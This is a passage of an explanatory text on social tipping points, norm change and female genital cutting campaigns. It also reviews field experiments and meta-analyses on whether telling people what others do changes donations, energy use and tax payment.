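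x = 1/2 − b/(2p)

A few people may switch earlier, hoping to speed up the change. The researchers varied the threshold in some groups by changing b and p. In other groups, they kept it at 43% and tried to change what people expected.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that abandoned blue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
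| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Reward for those who led the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |

In the baseline groups, no more than 20% ever chose green, even though nearly everyone eventually preferred it. With a threshold of 43%, b is only 0.14p, so the first person to choose green gained 0.14p and lost almost p. Even when the change succeeded, most people who tried to start it would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. Those who tried were generally more willing to take risks and disliked conformity more.

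Members who could set the penalty themselves set it too high. At first, people who still preferred blue chose high penalties. Later, people who would have gained from a change also chose them, to avoid the losses of a messy transition.

The hidden preferences Kuran describes can't fully explain these failures, because everyone knew how quickly preferences were shifting. Yet polls and public information often helped. People apparently needed to be confident that others would act, as well as know what others wanted. The researchers' later summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, reports 10 successes out of 12 for these two measures, one more success than the working paper reports.

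The threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. It predicts that change is unlikely when the tipping threshold is above about 35%, but half of the 30 groups in the last five conditions changed even though their threshold was 43%. Incentives alone therefore do not determine whether a group changes, and expectations can outweigh them.

### Why a name is easier to change than a norm

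In the naming game, both names have the same payoff, so nobody has a reason to prefer the old one once the new one is equally common. With many other norms, people still prefer the old behaviour at that point. If it is worth v more to a person than the new one, b is −v in the formula for the colour game, and the threshold becomes 1/2 + v/(2p). If v is 0.4p, the person waits until 70% have changed, and if v is greater than p, they never change. The threshold x* for cooperation among people who copy both success and the majority has the same form, with the cost of cooperating in place of v.

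A committed minority must then be larger. In the example with 12 remembered meetings, if people switch only when more than 70% of their partners (at least nine of the 12) used the new name, the minority must make up about 48% of the population, twice as much as before. If people merely keep the old name after a tie, it must make up about 29%. Centola and colleagues also simulated people biased towards the old convention and found that the minority had to be only slightly larger, which suggests that the bias they assumed was fairly mild.

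Groups do not always switch easily to a new behaviour, even when it pays better. Green eventually paid everyone more than blue, but the baseline groups never switched, because the first people to choose green lost a lot and nobody was committed to sticking with it.

The share of people who must act before the rest join varies from case to case. Theoretical work on conventions has suggested 10%, and observers of women's representation in organisations have suggested 30% to 40%. Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to be universal. The share depends on what people gain from each behaviour, how they punish those who deviate, what they remember, whom they know and whether the first people to act persist.

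The number of people who must cooperate before the rest join also depends on how people feel about inequality. In the model of *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can tip a population, do little or cause a backlash. Tipping is easier if the behaviour requires little sacrifice and many people dislike being better off than others. It is harder if many people are selfish or mainly dislike being worse off than others, since contributors end up worse off than free riders.

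### A tradition that may not be a convention

Female genital cutting has become the main test of whether campaigns can use tipping points outside the laboratory. According to the coordination account, families cut their daughters because other families expect it of a bride. If enough families who marry among themselves stopped together, their uncut daughters would have good marriage prospects and the rest would stop too. Some programmes therefore organise public declarations in which families promise to stop.

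If all families had the same threshold, almost every community would have a rate of female genital cutting close to zero or 100%. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this in Sudan in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* (2015). The study covered 45 communities in the state of Gezira, according to the World Economic Forum's *What will it take to end FGM?* (2015). To identify girls who had been cut, the researchers visited schools and recorded what girls said about cutting and whether they had henna on their feet.

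Rates of female genital cutting were almost never close to zero or 100%. In West Africa, differences between individuals and households account for 87% of the variation in the persistence of cutting, according to Bellemare, Novak and Steinmetz (2015), cited in a World Bank blog post. If cutting were a simple local convention, most of the variation would be between communities. The University of Zurich warned that public declarations might therefore just bring together families who were already inclined to stop.

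These findings count against a shared threshold, but not against social influence. Suppose half the families in a community would stop cutting once 10% of families had stopped, and the other half only once 90% had. Every family would follow a large enough majority, but if a campaign persuades 10%, the share that has stopped rises to 50% and stays there. The community could remain divided even if marriage prospects mattered to every family.

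### Whom to persuade first

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, modelled campaigns against such traditions in such mixed populations. They examined how many families stop because others have stopped, beyond those the campaign persuades directly. In the model, starting with the most receptive families, as campaigns often do, is the worst way to start a chain reaction, because many of those families would have followed others anyway.

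Suppose 100 families all practise cutting. Thirty would stop once 20% had stopped, forty once 40% had stopped, and thirty once 80% had stopped. A campaign persuades 20 families to stop whatever the others do:

| Families persuaded | Share who stop, step by step | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 most receptive | 20%, 30% | 10 |
| 20 at random (6, 8 and 6 from the three groups) | 20%, 44%, 76% | 56 |
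| 20 most resistant | 20%, 50%, 90%, 100% | 80 |

Resistant families, however, are harder to persuade. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people most in favour of female genital cutting were the least likely to respond to persuasion. If only five of the 20 resistant families stop cutting, no other families follow.

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr consider a random sample the most reliable target for starting a chain reaction, especially when people mainly associate with others who share their views. With a random sample, some families in each social circle stop, whereas a campaign among the receptive might never reach the other circles. But the advice depends on enough people responding. Suppose the campaign in the example persuades all the receptive families it approaches, half of the middle group and a quarter of the resistant ones. A campaign aimed at a random sample then persuades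 only 11 or 12 families, too few to start a chain reaction, while one aimed at the receptive persuades 30.

In their simulations, the distribution of thresholds before the campaign usually mattered more than the campaign's size or target. Many people followed those the campaign had persuaded when most were already open to change, but few did when most were resistant. Yanagizawa-Drott's (2026) survey of research on changing norms in developing countries distinguishes people's own values, material payoffs and social interactions. Each can change thresholds, so a campaign that changes values or payoffs may achieve more than one that relies on families to influence each other.

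Social influence can work against a campaign if people regard the tradition as part of their identity. In 1956, a council of male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned female genital cutting. Many people considered the council a tool of the colonial government, and over the next three years thousands defied the ban, including girls who cut each other with razor blades. In the model, when people want to differ from another group as well as match their own, one group may keep cutting because the other has stopped.

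## Does telling people what others do change behaviour outside the laboratory?

Telling people how many others already do the right thing is a cheap way to influence them. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) reports that nearly half of 746 American colleges in one survey had tried this against binge drinking by 2002. Most students overestimate how much their peers drink, so the colleges hoped students would drink less once they knew the true figures. But someone who drinks less gets most of the benefit themselves. We can learn more about cooperation from trials with donations, household energy and taxes, because the person who acts gives something up and others share the benefit.

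### Students and radio listeners

Each semester, the University of Zurich asked its students to give 7 Swiss francs to a loan fund for students in financial difficulty and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, had the university tell 1,000 randomly chosen students that 64% of students had contributed in the past, and another 1,000 that 46% had. Both figures were true, the higher from a recent semester and the lower from a ten-year average. Students decided anonymously. Those outside the experiment, except first-year students, served as a control group.

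The share of students who gave to at least one fund was 77.0% among those who read the higher figure, 74.7% among those who read the lower figure and 72.9% in the control group. The 2.3-point gap between the two messages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). But more than half of all students had given every time before and about 10% had never given, so many had little room to change. When Frey and Meier took past giving into account, the gap was a statistically significant 4.6 points for a student with an average record. Students with a mixed record of giving responded most.

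Frey and Meier also asked other students to guess what percentage of people contributed. Those who guessed 64% were about 11.5 percentage points more likely to give than those who guessed 46%, more than twice the gap the messages produced. Frey and Meier suggest that generous people assume others are generous too. Surveys that compare people's behaviour with their beliefs about others can therefore greatly exaggerate social influence.

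In *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution*, Shang and Croson (2009) studied how much people give rather than whether they give. Listeners phoned an American public radio station to pledge money during its 2003 fund drives. Before asking for the amount, the person who answered told some callers that another member had given $75, $180 or $300, and told the others nothing about another member's gift. The analysis covers 538 donors. Callers who heard about the $300 gift pledged $119.70 on average, 12% more than the $106.72 average among callers who heard about no gift. After adjusting for differences such as payment by instalments, Shang and Croson estimated the effect at about $11 to $40, depending on how they treated unusually large gifts.

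Mentioning a donation of $75, the median the year before, made no significant difference, and the results for $180 were inconsistent. Only new members clearly responded to the $300 donation, probably because they were less sure how much to give. Hardly anyone gave $300, but 41% of callers in the $300 group gave $120, one of the amounts that earned a thank-you gift, compared with 32% in the control group. A year later, 32% of the new members who had heard about the $300 donation renewed their membership, compared with 12% of those who hadn't heard about any donation.

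The callers were responding to one unusually generous member, not to a majority, so this is not frequency-dependent adoption. They had also already decided to give. A generous example may discourage some people who have not. *The Effect of Social Information on Giving from Lapsed Donors* reports that former donors who read about a large gift were less likely to give, but those who did give gave more. Sabato (2025), in *Thinking of norms—or being told what they are*, found the same pattern in a study with 376 participants. A replication of the radio experiment, *The Impact of Social Information on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2015), found no effect, but most of its donors were renewing members, and the original experiment had found no effect on renewing members either.

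### When the average makes people slacken

An average can also discourage people who already do better than average. Schultz and colleagues tested this with 290 households in San Marcos, California. They hung messages on people's doors showing how much electricity the household had used, how much the average household nearby had used, and how to save energy. On a randomly chosen half of the messages, they also drew a smiling face if the household had used less than average and a sad face if it had used more. These are the changes in daily use over the first week, in kilowatt-hours (kWh):

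| Message | Households above average | Households below average |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | −1.22 | +0.89 |
| Average and face | −1.72 | +0.24 |

Households that had used less energy than average increased their use after seeing the average alone, which Schultz and colleagues call a boomerang effect. This increase almost cancelled out the other households' savings, leaving a net saving of about 0.05 kWh per household, from a starting level of about 15 kWh. When households saw the faces as well as the average, the net saving was about 0.6 kWh, or 4%.

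However, every household received a message, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. A family that was away for part of the first fortnight would use little electricity then and more after returning. Among households whose messages had no faces, those above and below the average both moved about 19% of the way towards it. The same would happen without any message if households' successive readings had a correlation of about 0.81.

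Comparing the two randomly chosen halves avoids this problem. Among households below the average, use rose by 0.65 kWh less in those that saw a smiling face. This difference is about 1.4 standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published test results, so it could well be chance. Over the three weeks after the second message, the difference was 0.88 kWh, or about 2.0 standard errors, but this comparison leaves out 41 households that had crossed the average. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that approval helps, and weaker evidence that the average alone did harm.

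There was no boomerang effect overall in a much larger programme. The company Opower mailed reports that compared each home with about 100 neighbouring homes of similar size and heating type (J-PAL, *Opower*). Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, analysed trials with about 600,000 households, some of which received the reports and some of which served as controls. The reports reduced electricity use by 2.0% on average, about as much as a short-run price increase of 11% to 20% would. Use fell by 6.3% in the tenth of households that had used the most electricity, and by 0.3% in the tenth that had used the least.

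The reports also praised efficient households and gave advice on saving energy, so they do not show what the average alone would have done. But Allcott found that the category of approval a household received had no significant effect. Saving electricity also lowers a household's own bill, so someone who learns that similar homes use much less may cut back just to save money, without any wish to conform or contribute.

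### When most people misbehave

If most people do not cooperate, saying so may make misbehaviour seem normal. In Zurich, however, students who read that only 46% had contributed gave no less than the control group, even though this was below the 57% that other students had guessed on average. In a follow-up, *Does framing matter for conditional cooperation*, Meier (2006) told some students how many people had contributed and others the equivalent number who had not. Both groups gave more when contributions were more common, but the response was weaker among those told how many had not contributed.

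Campaigners can avoid advertising a low figure by describing a rising trend, for example that more and more people are eating less meat. The evidence that this works is weak. Weikertová and colleagues (2024), as summarised in Regression to the Meat's *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, found that such messages changed what people believed about the trend but barely changed their preference for vegetarian meals (a pooled effect of 0.07 standard deviations). Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff found in *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* that messages about trends worked better when they also expressed approval.

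### What people do and what they approve of

Telling a farmer that the neighbours come to clean the canal is different from telling the farmer that they think everyone should. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, separated these two kinds of expectation in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. They gave the deciding players information about what other deciders did and what those deciders thought people ought to do, which led the players to expect either selfishness or fairness in each.

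When players expected others to do one thing but believed they approved of another, they followed the expected behaviour. Beliefs about approval had no significant effect once Bicchieri and Xiao took expected behaviour into account. The other deciders had given their money to somebody else, so players were not simply repaying generosity. The result suggests that a campaigner who complains that everyone supports the work day but nobody comes will mostly persuade people to stay home.

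Field studies differ on whether people respond more to what others do or to what others approve of. Households in San Marcos that used less electricity than average faced a similar conflict, since they learned that their neighbours used more but received a smiling face for using less. Approval seems to have had about as much influence there as the neighbours' behaviour. In Sabato's second study, people gave more after thinking about what one ought to give than after thinking about what most people give.

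One reason for the disagreement may be that people infer what they should do from what others do, and also infer what others do from what others think they should do. Teunenbroek, Bekkers and Beersma (2020) describe research in which telling people that others had donated $5 also changed their beliefs about how much they should donate. Telling them that others thought they should donate $5 also changed their beliefs about how much others gave.

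### Reminders from the tax office

Hallsworth, List and colleagues (2016), in *The Behavioralist As Tax Collector*, tested messages about other taxpayers in two experiments with more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom. Adding a sentence about social norms to the tax authority's standard reminder letters increased the share of late payers who paid. According to the 2017 published version, descriptions of what other taxpayers did appeared to work better than statements about what people should do.

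These letters went to people who were late paying their tax, often because they lacked ready cash or had put it off, according to NBER's *Innovative Ways to Increase Tax Compliance*. The trial therefore shows that such messages can speed up payment, but not that they make people more honest about their income.

*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Asatryan and Antinyan, 2024), a meta-analysis of tax experiments, found that about a quarter of taxpayers complied without any message. A simple reminder added 2.7 percentage points. Appeals to tax morale, which include messages about what others pay, added another 1.4 points, while warnings about audits or penalties added 3.2. *What motivates people to pay their taxes* (Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues), a later series of experiments involving some of the same researchers, also found that messages about monitoring and enforcement had the most effect.

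### Why would a message work?

Frey and Meier suggest that the students may have responded because they wanted to follow a norm, to do their share because others had done theirs, or to support funds that seemed worthwhile because so many others supported them. The experiment does not show which of these motives was at work. Shame in front of others is an unlikely explanation, since the students decided anonymously, whereas the radio callers had to state their pledge to another person.

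Shang and Croson found that telling people about others' gifts changed their beliefs about what others gave and what was appropriate. People whose beliefs changed more also reported giving more. This fits an explanation based on information or norms, but generous people may also have been more willing to believe that others were generous.

The energy reports seem to have worked partly by drawing attention. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, found that households cut their use within days of receiving each of the first few reports, but soon began to drift back. In Allcott's earlier pilot study in Minnesota, households that received quarterly reports saved less as the months passed and more again after the next report. If people were responding only to new information about their neighbours, they would have little reason to forget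 it so quickly. The savings may also have faded because some of the advice was useful only in one season.

Two messages are also too few to establish the shape of an adoption curve. In Zurich, raising the reported share of contributors by 18 points, from 46% to 64%, raised giving by 4.6 points for a student with an average record. If students believed the figures, they might have put a weight of 26% on what others did and copied them in exact proportion, since 0.26 × 18 is about 4.6. Or they might have copied the majority of three random people, which would turn 46% into 44% and 64% into 70%, a difference of 26 points. A weight of 17% on that rule would also raise giving by about 4.6 points.

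Either way, the response was far too weak to create a tipping point between 46% and 64%. For that, giving would have had to rise by more than 18 points between the two figures. Giving could still jump sharply at some other share. Researchers who refuse to deceive people can use only true figures, and Frey and Meier had to find two.

### After correcting for publication bias

Journals are more likely to publish trials that find an effect. Small trials are imprecise, so those that find an effect often overestimate it. Statisticians can partly correct for this by checking whether smaller trials report larger effects, and whether results that fall just short of statistical significance are absent from the literature.

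Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, combined 89 trials on health behaviour with 85,759 participants. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies on behaviour such as saving energy and recycling, 32 of which tested social comparison. The table gives the average improvement in standard deviations.

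| Trials | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Norm messages on health | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| All climate trials | 0.093 | 0.000 |
| Climate trials of social comparison | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| Climate trials with over 500 people or households per condition | 0.028 | 0.021 |

If half of people would get vaccinated without a message, an effect of 0.14 would raise the share to about 56%, while an effect of 0.01 would barely change it.

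The corrections are uncertain, since small trials may report larger effects because their campaigns were more personal or intensive, not because journals did not publish the failures. When Hardaker and colleagues excluded the models that treat larger effects in small trials as a sign of bias, the average for all climate trials was 0.064, and the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. The first row of the table is also only indirect evidence about cooperation, because many health behaviours mainly benefit the person who changes.

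An average near zero can also arise when some messages work and others backfire. Papakonstantinou and colleagues estimate that true effects vary between health trials with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these effects follow a bell curve around 0.01, about 30% of messages improve behaviour by more than 0.1, and about 26% worsen it by more than 0.1. One of the largest effects came from a state-wide media campaign that ran for 15 months, whereas many of the other trials sent a single message. But after correction, neither the type of message, how people received it, nor the behaviour it targeted reliably predicted success.

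In *Social Norms and Charitable Giving*, Chapman, Spence and colleagues (2026) combined 113 samples totalling 100,469 people and found a correlation of 0.18 between norms and giving. It was stronger for norms about what people approve of than for norms about what they do, and stronger for norms that people had internalised than for those that researchers presented to them. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect generous people's beliefs about others, as in Frey and Meier's survey. Chapman and colleagues found effects only in published studies, and only in those whose researchers had not registered their plans in advance, which is a strong warning sign of selective reporting.

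Allcott's 2% saving is compatible with these corrected averages. Electricity use in San Marcos averaged 15.03 kWh a day, with a standard deviation of 7.10, so a 2% saving there would be only about 0.04 standard deviations. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial would need about 40,000 observations to detect an effect of 0.028 reliably. The Opower trials were large enough to measure effects this small, but most other trials were not.

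The evidence supports little of the early optimism beyond small gains in some settings. A 2% saving can be worthwhile for electricity companies, which by 2012 were sending these reports to 6.2 million American households. But an irrigation association that needs most of its farmers to turn up at the canal would require a far stronger response than any of these messages reliably produced.
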